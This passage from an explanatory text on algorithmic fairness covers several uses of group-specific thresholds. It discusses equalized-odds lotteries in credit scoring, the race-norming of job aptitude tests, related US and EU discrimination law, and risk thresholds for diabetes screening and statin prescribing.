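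The best point that all groups can reach is on the boundary of the area that lies under all the curves. The group with the lowest curve at that point can usually keep a fixed threshold, while the lender adds randomness to its decisions about the other groups, making those decisions less accurate. In the credit data, the scores predicted default most accurately for white people. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) repeated the analysis and found that the Hispanic group had the lowest curve at the best point and was the only group with a single threshold.

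A lower curve means the score is worse at separating defaulters from non-defaulters in that group, not that the group defaults more. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) also found another widely used credit score less informative about traditionally under-served groups, mainly because thin credit files contain little information for any model to use.

Even equal opportunity requires a lottery for groups A and B, because they have only three possible scores. Selecting everyone in B who scores 0.8 gives a true positive rate of 68%. To match that rate in A, the decision maker can select everyone who scores 0.8 and a random 79% of those who score 0.5. The false positive rates are then 27% in A and 24% in B, a difference that equal opportunity allows.

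Equalized odds requires a different lottery:

- In A, select everyone who scores 0.8 and 59% of those who score 0.5. This selects about 128 of the 590 people without the outcome and 248 of the 410 with it.
- In B, select 89.5% of those who score 0.8 and nobody else. This selects about 90 of the 410 people without the outcome and 358 of the 590 with it.

Both groups now have a false positive rate of about 22% and a true positive rate of about 61%. This is one of several solutions, and the lotteries in the example of Reich and Vijaykumar's method gave another, with rates of 29% and 71% for both groups. A decision maker who breaks even at a 50% chance of the outcome would prefer the lotteries' rates, while one who breaks even at 60% would prefer 22% and 61%.

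### Objections to deciding by lot

In the equalized-odds solution for A and B, a person with a score of 0.5 has a 59% chance of selection in A and no chance in B. The solution leaves out about 52 people in B who score 0.8 and selects 177 people in A who score 0.5. The error rates are equal, but a person who lost the draw could reasonably complain that someone with a lower score was selected.

Small and colleagues found similar problems in the credit data, where scores range from 0 to 100. Under the rule, a white applicant with a score of 25 had the same 50% chance of a loan as one with a score of 49.5, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one who scored 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant had.

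Small and colleagues instead let the chance of approval rise smoothly with the score between a group's two thresholds. The white applicant with a score of 49.5 was then between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to be approved as the one with 25, depending on the curve they chose. Accuracy hardly changed, and the error rates remained almost equal. This is possible because a group whose target point lies below its ROC curve can reach that point through many lotteries. The smoother rule preserves the order of scores and avoids sudden jumps in the chance of approval, but many decisions are still random.

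*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) lists further objections. A lottery discards useful information and imposes errors at random rather than on the people whose risk is hardest to predict. It can also harm one group without helping the other. For example, a lender might equalize error rates by making decisions about white applicants less accurate while leaving decisions about black applicants unchanged.

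Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds for its effect on lenders' incentives. Under the maximum-profit rule, a lender may find it too expensive to learn how to predict repayment in a small group, and the group's creditworthy members lose out. Equalized odds shifts more of that loss to the lender. Its decisions about every group can be only as accurate as its decisions about the group it predicts worst, so better data on that group raises profit on all its lending. This argument is good when the lender can improve its data, but weaker if the problem is thin credit files, because one lender cannot give applicants a longer borrowing history. Until its predictions improve, the lender approves slightly fewer non-defaulters in every group than it would under equal opportunity.

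In an example by Cruz and Hardt, making the groups' error rates exactly equal required random decisions, but fixed thresholds were enough when the rates could differ by up to five percentage points.

### Threshold adjustment and fairness-constrained training

Cruz and Hardt found that applying group-specific thresholds to the most accurate model worked at least as well as training models to be fair. Many earlier papers had reported the opposite, which Cruz and Hardt attribute to two flaws in the comparisons. Researchers had compared methods that started from models of different quality, and they had required exact equality from threshold adjustment while allowing other methods some inequality.

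Suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 20 percentage points in error rates, and a model trained under a fairness constraint is 78% accurate with a gap of five points. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt make them comparable by "unprocessing" the constrained model, which means keeping its score but choosing the group-specific thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If its accuracy rises only to 79%, the ordinary model has the more accurate score. Adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds until its gap is also five points should then give at least 78% accuracy.

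The main experiments covered five prediction tasks based on census data, including income, employment and health insurance coverage, each with 0.6 million to 2.3 million people. The groups were white, black, Asian and another race. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods and unprocessed all 1,000 models to find the most accurate one. They adjusted that model's thresholds and tested the results on people whose data they had not used before.

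Fairness-constrained training was still useful on three of the five tasks, where it produced the most accurate score once Cruz and Hardt had removed the constraint. They suggest that these methods may benefit from using more computing power, since one popular method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

A theorem in the 2016 paper helps explain why threshold adjustment succeeds. Suppose that at every threshold, a score's true and false positive rates in each group are within d of those of the best possible score. If no single error has a loss above 1, adjusting the score's thresholds gives an expected loss at most 2√2 × d above the lowest that any rule with equalized odds can achieve. When d is 0.01, the extra loss is less than 0.03. On tabular data, standard methods probably produce scores close to the best possible.

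Cruz and Hardt did not test images, text or lending data, and they could include only methods with usable software. They avoided a popular German credit dataset because it covers only 1,000 people from the 1970s and does not reliably record their sex. Other researchers have constructed artificial cases in which threshold adjustment performs worse than constrained training.

### Loans that lower borrowers' scores

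The five rules treat each applicant's score as fixed, but a loan can change it. Repaying improves a borrower's credit history, and defaulting may make it harder to borrow again. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) used the same credit data to study how lending thresholds affect a group's average score.

They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability r, the average change is

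75r − 150(1 − r),

which is positive when r is above two thirds. The lender needs a higher probability. If a default costs four times as much as it earns from a repaid loan, it breaks even at 80%. If a default costs ten times as much, it breaks even at 91%. The table measures its profit in multiples of what it earns from a repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Average change in the borrower's score | Lender's average profit if a default costs 4 | Lender's average profit if a default costs 10 |
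|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −37.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 70% | +7.5 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| 85% | +41.25 | +0.25 | −0.65 |
| 95% | +63.75 | +0.75 | +0.45 |

A lender that maximizes profit refuses some people who would benefit from a loan on average, such as those with a 70% chance of repaying. Lowering the threshold for a disadvantaged group can therefore raise the group's average score at first. Once the threshold drops below a two-thirds chance of repaying, the additional borrowers' scores fall on average, which reduces the group's gain and can eventually outweigh it. Liu and colleagues plot the group's average score change against the share of the group approved, and call this the "outcome curve".

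The simulated population was 18% black and 82% white. When a default cost the lender four times what it earned from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score below what it would have been with no loans, because the lender approved so many people who were unlikely to repay. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the lender was stricter with everyone, and demographic parity did not lower the group's average score. Equal opportunity did not lower it in either case, and in the first case it had about the same effect on the black group as maximizing profit.

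Liu and colleagues prove that in some populations, demographic parity raises the disadvantaged group's average score while equal opportunity lowers it. Equal opportunity can also lead a lender to approve fewer people in that group than it would if it only maximized profit. This can happen when the group is very unequal internally, so that its few members who are likely to repay already qualify at a higher rate than likely repayers in the other group.

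The results depend heavily on what the lender knows. If the lender underestimates how likely a group's members are to repay, it lends them too little, and a fairness requirement is more likely to help. The simulation also assumes that a refusal does not affect an applicant's score and that the average score measures a group's welfare well, though a loan that pays for training or prevents an eviction could be worth having even with a high risk of default.

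If a regulator wants to improve a group's finances, Liu and colleagues suggest that the lender choose the threshold that raises the group's average score most, subject to a limit on lost profit. The lender would need a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers, but it would not need to compare approval or error rates between groups.

### Missing outcomes for rejected applicants

A lender's threshold also limits the data it collects, because it learns only whether the applicants it approves repay. It therefore has little evidence about calibration below the threshold, and it needs that evidence to decide whether the threshold is too high.

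*Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications made in 2012 to the American online lender LendingClub, which approved 53,367 of them. About 16% of the approved borrowers defaulted. None of the applicants with credit scores below 660, who made up 46% of the total, received a loan. Even if every approved borrower's score was accurate, the data could not show whether an applicant at 640 was much riskier than one at 660.

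Lenders use "reject inference", a family of statistical methods, to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines its use on data from a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The default rate among all applicants would be 1.7% if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, and 61% if all of them would have. Reject inference narrows this range by making assumptions about the rejected applicants, and the paper concludes that the bank's data do not determine the correction for their missing outcomes. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that when lenders repeatedly retrain a model with such methods, its accuracy can rise while its true positive rate collapses.

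Selection can distort the evidence above the threshold too. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a study of advertising systems, points out that a score calibrated on everyone may not be calibrated on the people or items selected. Suppose 200 loan applicants have a score of 0.8. Half have secure jobs and a 90% chance of repaying, and half have insecure jobs and a 70% chance. The score is calibrated, since 80% would repay. But if a loan officer approves only those with secure jobs, 90% of the borrowers repay, and the score appears to be ten percentage points too low. If officers check job security for black applicants but not for white ones, the same score will seem to mean different things for the two races, even if it is calibrated within both.

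The Federal Reserve noticed a similar effect among the lowest scores in the 2003 data. About 16% of new accounts opened by people in the lowest fifth of scores went bad, and the Federal Reserve thought the rate would probably have been higher if lenders had approved more of these people. The any-account measure that Hardt and colleagues used is less affected by this problem because it includes people who were still repaying old debts but could not get a new loan. But it measures how those people handled their existing debts, and it leaves out anyone without a credit record.

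A lender can obtain the missing evidence by approving some applicants below its threshold at random. Because the lender chooses randomly among applicants with the same score, the borrowers' repayment rate is an unbiased estimate for everyone with that score. The lotteries used for equalized odds also produce this evidence, but only for scores between a group's two thresholds. Extending random approval to lower scores would increase the lender's losses from defaults and, under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues, lower the average score of borrowers with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

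## Job-test scores ranked within racial groups

US employment offices used race-specific thresholds on real job applicants in the 1980s, whereas Hardt and colleagues only simulated them for lending. The offices gave applicants the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) and referred the highest scorers to employers. On average, black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. According to Gottfredson's *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, the US Employment Service feared that employers would avoid the test because a racial gap in hiring could get them sued.

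The service ranked applicants only against people of the same group. Staff converted each raw score into a percentile among black, Hispanic or "other" workers, using separate tables for five families of jobs. In one job family, a raw score of 300 put a black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group, and applicants did not know that the conversion depended on race. The practice became known as "race-norming".

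In another job family, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both received a percentile of 70. An employer who interviewed everyone at 70 or above was in effect using a raw-score threshold of 283 for black applicants and 327 for white applicants. Adjusting scores by group is equivalent to setting a different threshold for each group.

The Justice Department threatened to sue the service for discriminating against white applicants. In 1986 the department and the service agreed that the service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, had reviewed it. The committee reported in 1989.

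### How well the test predicted job performance

The committee estimated an average correlation of 0.3 between test scores and job performance, with most jobs between 0.2 and 0.4. According to the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a correlation of 0.3 means that a worker at the 84th percentile on the test has a 62% chance of above-average job performance, and a worker at the 16th percentile has a 38% chance.

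The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* compares black and non-minority workers in 72 studies. The average correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.12 for black workers and 0.19 for non-minority workers. A single prediction equation for everyone was more likely to overestimate black workers' performance than to underestimate it. The overestimate was typically 0.05 standard deviations for black workers with low scores and 0.18 for those with high scores.

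Most of the studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. The committee cited a review by Kraiger and Ford in which white raters placed the average white worker above 64% of black workers, while black raters placed the average black worker above 67% of white workers. If supervisors underrated black workers, the test could appear to overpredict their performance when it did not. But another review found that racial gaps were about as large on objective measures as on ratings, so biased ratings probably don't explain the whole difference.

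### The error-rate argument for adjusting scores

The committee argued that a test can predict performance without bias and still reject too many capable people from a lower-scoring group. Its example was a group of 91 white and 45 black employed carpenters. It used arbitrary thresholds to classify their test results as pass or fail and their work as good or poor. Gottfredson later simulated raising every black carpenter's score by about one standard deviation. The table gives the usual error rates for both sets of counts, treating good work as the outcome.

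| | White | Black | Black, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 76% | 29% | 69% |
| False negative rate | 15% | 50% | 13% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 17% | 59% |
| Positive predictive value | 87% | 62% | 45% |

Half of the good black carpenters failed the test, compared with 15% of the good white carpenters. Richard Seymour, a civil rights lawyer, took similar results as proof that the test underpredicted black workers' performance. The committee disagreed because black carpenters who passed were less likely to be good workers than white carpenters who passed. It attributed the unequal error rates to the difference in average scores. This is infra-marginality again, and *Measurement invariance versus selection invariance* shows that it can arise even when a test measures ability the same way in both groups.

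The size of the problem depends on how well the test predicts performance. Suppose two groups' average test scores differ by m standard deviations, and the same equation predicts performance in both, with a correlation of r. Their average performance then differs by only rm. Among workers who perform equally well, the average difference in test scores is

m − r(rm) = (1 − r²)m.

If m is 1 and r is 0.3, the groups differ by 0.3 standard deviations in performance, but equally good workers from the two groups differ by an average of 0.91 standard deviations on the test. The committee considered adding 0.91 standard deviations to minority applicants' scores. Ranking by percentile within each group in effect adds the full difference of 1, so the two adjustments have almost the same effect. The formula would give no adjustment for a perfect test, but within-group percentiles would still remove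 the entire gap.

To compare referral rules, the committee assumed a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between the groups' average test scores and a correlation of 0.2 between scores and job performance within each group. If offices refer 20% of majority applicants, they refer 4% of minority applicants when they rank by raw score, 20% when they rank within groups, and 19% when they use the performance-based adjustment. Either adjustment lowers the correlation between the ranking and performance across all applicants from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test overpredicts black workers' performance, the correlation falls by about twice as much. The committee thought the loss would be trivial for an employer that hires one applicant in three, but larger for one with 10 or 20 candidates for each job.

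The committee recommended that offices keep adjusting scores for black and Hispanic applicants, but also tell employers which group each percentile refers to and the chance of above-average performance implied by the unadjusted score. In the committee's example, a black applicant at the 84th percentile of black applicants and a white applicant at the 50th percentile of white applicants both have a 50% chance. The committee also suggested studying a plan to refer everyone who qualified under either the adjusted or the unadjusted ranking, so that no white applicant would lose a referral because of the adjustment.

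Gottfredson objected that any unbiased but imperfect test fails the committee's standard when groups have different average scores. The adjustment also helps minority applicants who score just below the threshold, while capable low scorers of every race are still rejected. She accused the committee of presenting a political decision as a scientific one. Her criticism is partly right, because statistics can measure the carpenters' false negative rates for a given test and threshold but cannot show that equalizing them is worth lowering the positive predictive value for black carpenters from 62% to 45%.

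### Criteria from the 1960s and 1970s

Test researchers had debated the same choice long before the committee met. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) matches those researchers' criteria to modern ones. Let S be the test score and t(g) the threshold for group g, and let Y be 1 if a person would succeed and 0 if not.

- Anne Cleary (1968) called a test unbiased if one regression line predicts performance in every group, so that E(Y | S = s, G = g) = a + bs. Her Y could also be a graded measure, such as college marks. The modern counterpart is the weaker form of calibration, with equal outcome rates at each score.
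- Robert Thorndike (1971) wanted P(S ≥ t(g) | G = g) / P(Y = 1 | G = g) to be equal across groups. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. This rule has no common modern equivalent.
- Nancy Cole (1973) wanted P(S ≥ t(g) | Y = 1, G = g) to be equal across groups, which is equal opportunity.

In *Bias in Selection*, Cole also describes a rule by Einhorn and Bass that requires applicants at the threshold to have the same chance of success in every group, like the maximum-profit rule in lending. She objects that when a test predicts poorly for a group, such a rule can raise the group's threshold and penalize its members for the test's weakness. Her own rule instead protects applicants who would succeed.

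Richard Darlington (1971) compared several criteria by writing them as correlations. Let r(G,S) be the correlation between group and score, and so on:

1. r(G,S) = r(G,Y) / r(S,Y), which follows from Cleary's criterion.
2. r(G,S) = r(G,Y), which corresponds to Thorndike's.
3. r(G,S) = r(G,Y) × r(S,Y), the counterpart of equalized odds for the whole score.
4. r(G,S) = 0, the counterpart of demographic parity.

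The matches with modern criteria are exact only under assumptions such as normally distributed scores. If performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group and 0.5 with score, the four definitions require correlations of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 between group and score. Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria conflict unless the test is perfect or performance is uncorrelated with group. Kleinberg and colleagues proved their similar theorem 45 years later.

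Darlington preferred to state openly the value of selecting minority applicants. He proposed predicting Y − kC instead of performance, Y, where C is 1 for majority applicants and 0 for minority applicants, and k is the amount of performance an institution would give up to select a minority applicant. If k is zero, the rule selects on predicted performance alone.

### Petersen and Novick's objection

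In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick pointed out that a rule for fair selection should also be fair when restated as a rule for rejection, and that Thorndike's usually is not. Suppose a college admits 40% of a group in which 50% would succeed, and 64% of a group in which 80% would. Both selection rates are 0.8 times the success rate, as Thorndike required. But the college rejects 60% of the first group and 36% of the second. These rejection rates are 1.2 and 1.8 times the groups' failure rates, so the same rule applied to rejections is unfair to the second group.

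*A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* proposes a way around this paradox. If the college can admit 65% of all applicants, it should define success as the level of performance that 65% of them could reach. Thorndike's rule then makes each group's selection rate equal its success rate, so the rejection and failure rates match too. But the article also shows that, given the usual assumptions, any disparity in selection can satisfy Thorndike's rule under some definition of acceptable performance.

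Cole's criterion has a similar problem. With adjusted scores, good black and white carpenters have almost the same chance of passing, but poor black carpenters pass more often than poor white ones. An employer who wanted to treat poor workers equally would choose a different threshold. Petersen and Novick considered requiring equal pass rates across groups for both good and poor workers, which is equalized odds, but rejected it because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that this was mistaken. The lotteries for groups A and B, for example, satisfy equalized odds with base rates of 41% and 59%.

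Petersen and Novick concluded that institutions should assign a value to each possible result and maximize the expected total. If a college counts a successful student as a gain of 1 and an unsuccessful one as a loss of 1, it should admit anyone with more than a 50% chance of success. If it values success by a disadvantaged student at 1.5, the threshold for disadvantaged students becomes 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. The thresholds would still differ by group, but the college would have to justify the value of 1.5 rather than an equal error rate. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on mathematical criteria for test fairness largely stopped soon afterwards.

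### The Civil Rights Act of 1991

Congress ended race-norming two years after the committee endorsed it. Gottfredson recounts that the committee's definition of fairness had appeared in the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. Opponents were already calling the 1991 version a "quota bill", and the bill's embarrassed sponsors accepted a ban on score adjustments.

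The Act makes it unlawful, when selecting or referring applicants, to "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results" of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It therefore prohibits both race-norming and the equivalent practice of setting a different threshold for each group. It makes no exception for corrections that make predictions more accurate. If a test underpredicted women's performance, an employer could improve calibration within groups by adding points to women's scores, but would apparently break the law by doing so.

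Courts have allowed some physical tests to set different standards for men and women. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees to do 14. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that such standards are lawful if they reflect physiological differences and are equally demanding for both sexes.

### Disparate impact and a shared threshold

American law calls unequal treatment because of race or sex "disparate treatment". A rule that treats everyone alike can still be unlawful if it has a "disparate impact", meaning that it excludes one group more often without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court established this doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). According to FindLaw's summary, the company's diploma and test requirements disproportionately excluded black workers and were unrelated to job performance.

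The 1991 Act also wrote disparate impact into the statute. According to the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination, a plaintiff must first show that a test has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group. The employer must then prove that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally useful alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Evidence that a score predicts performance equally well for both groups can help an employer justify the test, but it does not remove the difference in selection rates.

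An employer cannot set a separate threshold for each race, but it can change the threshold for everyone. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The table shows what meeting that ratio would require for two groups whose scores are normally distributed, with averages 0.9 standard deviations apart, the gap the committee assumed.

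| Majority applicants who pass | Minority applicants who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 18% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 48% | 0.60 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.81 |

The employer would have to pass almost 95% of majority applicants to meet the guideline, and would then need another way to choose among them. Ranking them by the same test would bring back most of the disparity, while choosing at random would discard most of the information in the scores. In the committee's analysis, random referral above a minimum score reduced the correlation with performance from 0.22 to 0.13 or less, and minority applicants still had much lower referral rates. An employer may do better by using a different test or adding other evidence of ability.

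Discarding test results because of their racial distribution is also legally risky. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of firefighters' promotion exams because few black candidates would have qualified. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have exposed it to disparate-impact liability. The Court did not object to employers considering how to give every group a fair opportunity when they design a test. An employer therefore faces less legal risk if it chooses and justifies a shared threshold before anyone takes the test.

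### American law since 2023

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. Under the decision, Darlington's proposal would be hard to apply lawfully if the favoured group is racial. The decision also makes race-specific test thresholds harder for public bodies to defend outside employment. Employment law already banned such thresholds, and the decision did not directly change it.

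The government has also cut back enforcement of disparate-impact law. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organizations that receive federal funds. The Federal Trade Commission later stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected job applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact.

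In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed ending disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and restricting special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can offer credit to disadvantaged groups on easier terms. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed against the resulting rule in October 2026. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

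Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the CFPB also withdrew its 2020 advice on setting up special purpose programmes. Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026) reports that seven agencies withdrew a 2022 statement encouraging such programmes. Lenders that use the same threshold for every group now face less federal pressure over unequal approval rates, but they also have less scope to set a lower threshold for a disadvantaged group. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims against mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows such claims.

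### European law

EU law draws a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Setting a higher threshold for one sex or ethnic group is normally direct discrimination. A shared threshold that puts one group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Kalliri* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Greek rule that all police recruits must be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule excluded far more women than men, and the Court doubted that it was necessary, because the police could test physical fitness directly.

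EU law allows some "positive action" for under-represented groups, but the Court of Justice has set limits. In *Marschall* (1997), it allowed a German rule that favoured women over equally qualified men for promotion, provided that an individual man could still win on other grounds. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule under which a sufficiently qualified woman could get a university post over a better-qualified man. A lower threshold for women would usually fail for the same reason, since a woman could be selected over a man with a higher score.

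British law also permits preferences between equally qualified candidates. Cheshire Police relied on this rule when it treated all 127 candidates who passed its selection process as equally qualified and gave priority to those from under-represented groups. In *Furlong* (2019), an employment tribunal ruled against the force, finding that passing the same threshold did not make the candidates equally qualified because some had performed much better than others.

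## Medical screening for diabetes and heart disease

American employers are not allowed to use different test thresholds for different races, but official advice on diabetes screening suggests a lower body mass index (BMI) threshold for Asian Americans than for other people. BMI is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors use it as a score when they decide whom to test, although it is not a probability.

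In 2021, the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises doctors on preventive care, recommended testing adults aged 35 to 70 for diabetes if they have a BMI of 25 or more. Someone 1.70 metres tall reaches a BMI of 25 at about 72 kg.

### BMI thresholds and diabetes risk

*Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States* (Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues, 2022) used survey data on 19,335 American adults to estimate how common diabetes is at each BMI in four racial and ethnic groups. Among white 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25, an estimated 1.4% had diabetes. The paper then estimated the BMI at which 35-year-olds in each of the other groups had the same risk. The last column shows the uncertainty in these BMI estimates.

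| Group | Share with diabetes at age 35 and a BMI of 25 | BMI with a risk of 1.4% | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.4% | 25 | |
| Hispanic | 3.0% | 18.5 | below 18.5 to 24 |
| Black | 3.5% | below 18.5 | below 18.5 to 23 |
| Asian | 3.8% | 20 | below 18.5 to 23 |

People with the same BMI have different rates of diabetes in different groups, so BMI fails even the weaker form of calibration. A single BMI threshold of 25 therefore sets a different risk threshold for each group. A white 35-year-old qualifies for a test at a risk of 1.4%, but an Asian American of the same age does not qualify until the risk is 3.8%.

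A clinic could correct this by converting BMI into risk. Let r(b, g) be the risk of diabetes for people in group g with a BMI of b. This risk is a score calibrated within groups, and the clinic could test everyone for whom it is at least t. Alternatively, the clinic could keep using BMI and give each group its own threshold b(g), chosen so that the risk at that BMI is t. Since risk rises with BMI,

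r(b, g) ≥ t exactly when b ≥ b(g),

and the clinic would test the same people either way. For 35-year-olds and a t of 1.4%, the BMI thresholds are the ones in the table.

Race-norming also amounted to a separate threshold for each group, but it equalized referral rates, whereas the BMI thresholds equalize risk across groups for people who only just qualify. Someone who saw only the thresholds would need data on outcomes to tell which of the two they equalized.

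The exact BMI thresholds are less certain than the principle. Doctors usually class a BMI below 18.5 as underweight, so the estimate for black Americans would mean testing almost all of them from age 35, but the data are also consistent with a threshold of 23. The survey was too small for Aggarwal and colleagues to examine differences within each group, and "Asian American" covers people with very different ancestries. Equal risk justifies equal treatment only if people at the same risk benefit equally from testing, whatever their group.

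Official advice accounts for some of the differences in risk between groups. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force suggests a BMI threshold of 23 for Asian Americans, because differences in body fat make the usual thresholds understate their risk. This is at the top of the range that Aggarwal and colleagues found. For black, Hispanic and Native American people, among others, the task force suggests considering tests at a younger age, but not at a lower BMI. A black 35-year-old with a BMI of 24 therefore falls below the threshold, despite having a higher estimated risk than a white 35-year-old who qualifies with a BMI of 25.

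### Heart disease risk and statins

Doctors decide whether to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, partly by estimating a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. From 2013, American guidelines relied on the "pooled cohort equations", which use age, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes, and have separate versions for each sex and for black and white patients. The guidelines recommended a statin at a risk of 7.5% or more and a high-intensity statin at 20% or more.

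These thresholds depend on how much the drug helps. In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, Diao, Shi and colleagues assume that statins cut the risk by a quarter, which would lower a 7.5% risk by about 1.9 percentage points. By the cost-loss rule, a threshold of 7.5% makes sense if ten years of side effects and daily pills are about as bad as a 1.9% chance of a heart attack or stroke.

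This reasoning works only if a score of 7.5% means a risk of 7.5%. According to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, the pooled cohort equations overestimate present-day risk by 40% to 80%. Patients who scored 7.5% therefore had a real risk of about 4.2% to 5.4%, so doctors who followed the guideline were using a lower threshold than intended.

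### Recalibration and equalized odds

Researchers at Stanford University compared two ways of making a heart-risk score fairer, using data on 25,619 people from six long-running studies. They divided people into four groups by sex and by whether they were black. One way was to train an ordinary model and then recalibrate its scores separately for each group. The other was to train a model with a penalty for differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates at the guideline's two thresholds.

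The researchers estimated the real risk of people whose score was exactly at the threshold. The table gives the results for all groups together.

| Model | Real risk at a score of 7.5% | Real risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated for each group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained for equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

Recalibration made the 7.5% threshold more accurate in every group but widened the gaps in error rates between groups. The standard deviation of the four groups' false negative rates at that threshold rose from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points. One would expect this trade-off from Chouldechova's identity when base rates differ.

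At a score of 20%, recalibration did not help individual groups, although calibration looked perfect on average. Among black men who scored 20%, the estimated real risk was about 17% before recalibration and 27% after it. Recalibration used only about 2,560 people, few of them at high risk, so these estimates are very uncertain. A hospital that recalibrates a score for a small group may make it less accurate at its decision threshold.

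Training for equalized odds brought the groups' false positive rates closer together and hardly changed how well the model ranked patients. But the scores no longer matched patients' real risk, so a doctor who followed the guideline would recommend statins to people with a real risk of 5%, but would not recommend a high-intensity statin to someone with a real risk of 35%. Recalibrating the scores would correct this but probably bring back the gaps in error rates. Reich and Vijaykumar's method can keep a score calibrated while equalizing error rates, but it is designed for one threshold and the guideline had two.

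### Net benefit

Net benefit measures how much good a rule for treating patients does, counting both the people it helps and the people it treats unnecessarily. For a threshold t, it is

net benefit = TPR × P(Y = 1) − FPR × P(Y = 0) × t/(1 − t),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The first term is the share of patients who receive treatment and would otherwise have the outcome. The second is the share who receive treatment without needing it, multiplied by a weight that comes from the threshold. Among 1,000 people with a 7.5% risk, 75 would have a heart attack or stroke and 925 would not. If treating people at this risk is only just worthwhile, 925 unnecessary treatments cancel out 75 useful ones, so each unnecessary treatment counts as 75/925, or 0.081.

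Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients, of whom 600 have a risk of 5%, 300 have a risk of 10% and 100 have a risk of 20%. With a calibrated score and a threshold of 7.5%, the doctor treats 400 patients, 50 of whom would have had a heart attack or stroke. The net benefit is 50 − 350 × 0.081, or about 21.6 per 1,000 patients. If the score is 60% too high, the patients with a 5% risk score 8%, so the doctor treats all 1,000 and the net benefit falls to 5.4.

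All of this loss comes from the patients near the threshold because, as with the rain forecasts, miscalibration does harm only when it changes a decision. Patients with risks of 10% and 20% receive treatment whether or not the score is inflated. If the score were only 40% too high, patients with a 5% risk would score 7%, and nobody's treatment would change.

Treating one more patient with risk r changes the total by

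r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t) = (r − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive when r is greater than t. As in the optimal-threshold theorem for pretrial detention, one threshold is therefore best for every group if the score is calibrated within groups and each kind of error is equally bad in all of them. If a score is miscalibrated, doctors can also correct the threshold instead. For example, if patients who score 12% have a real risk of 7.5%, doctors should treat at a score of 12%.

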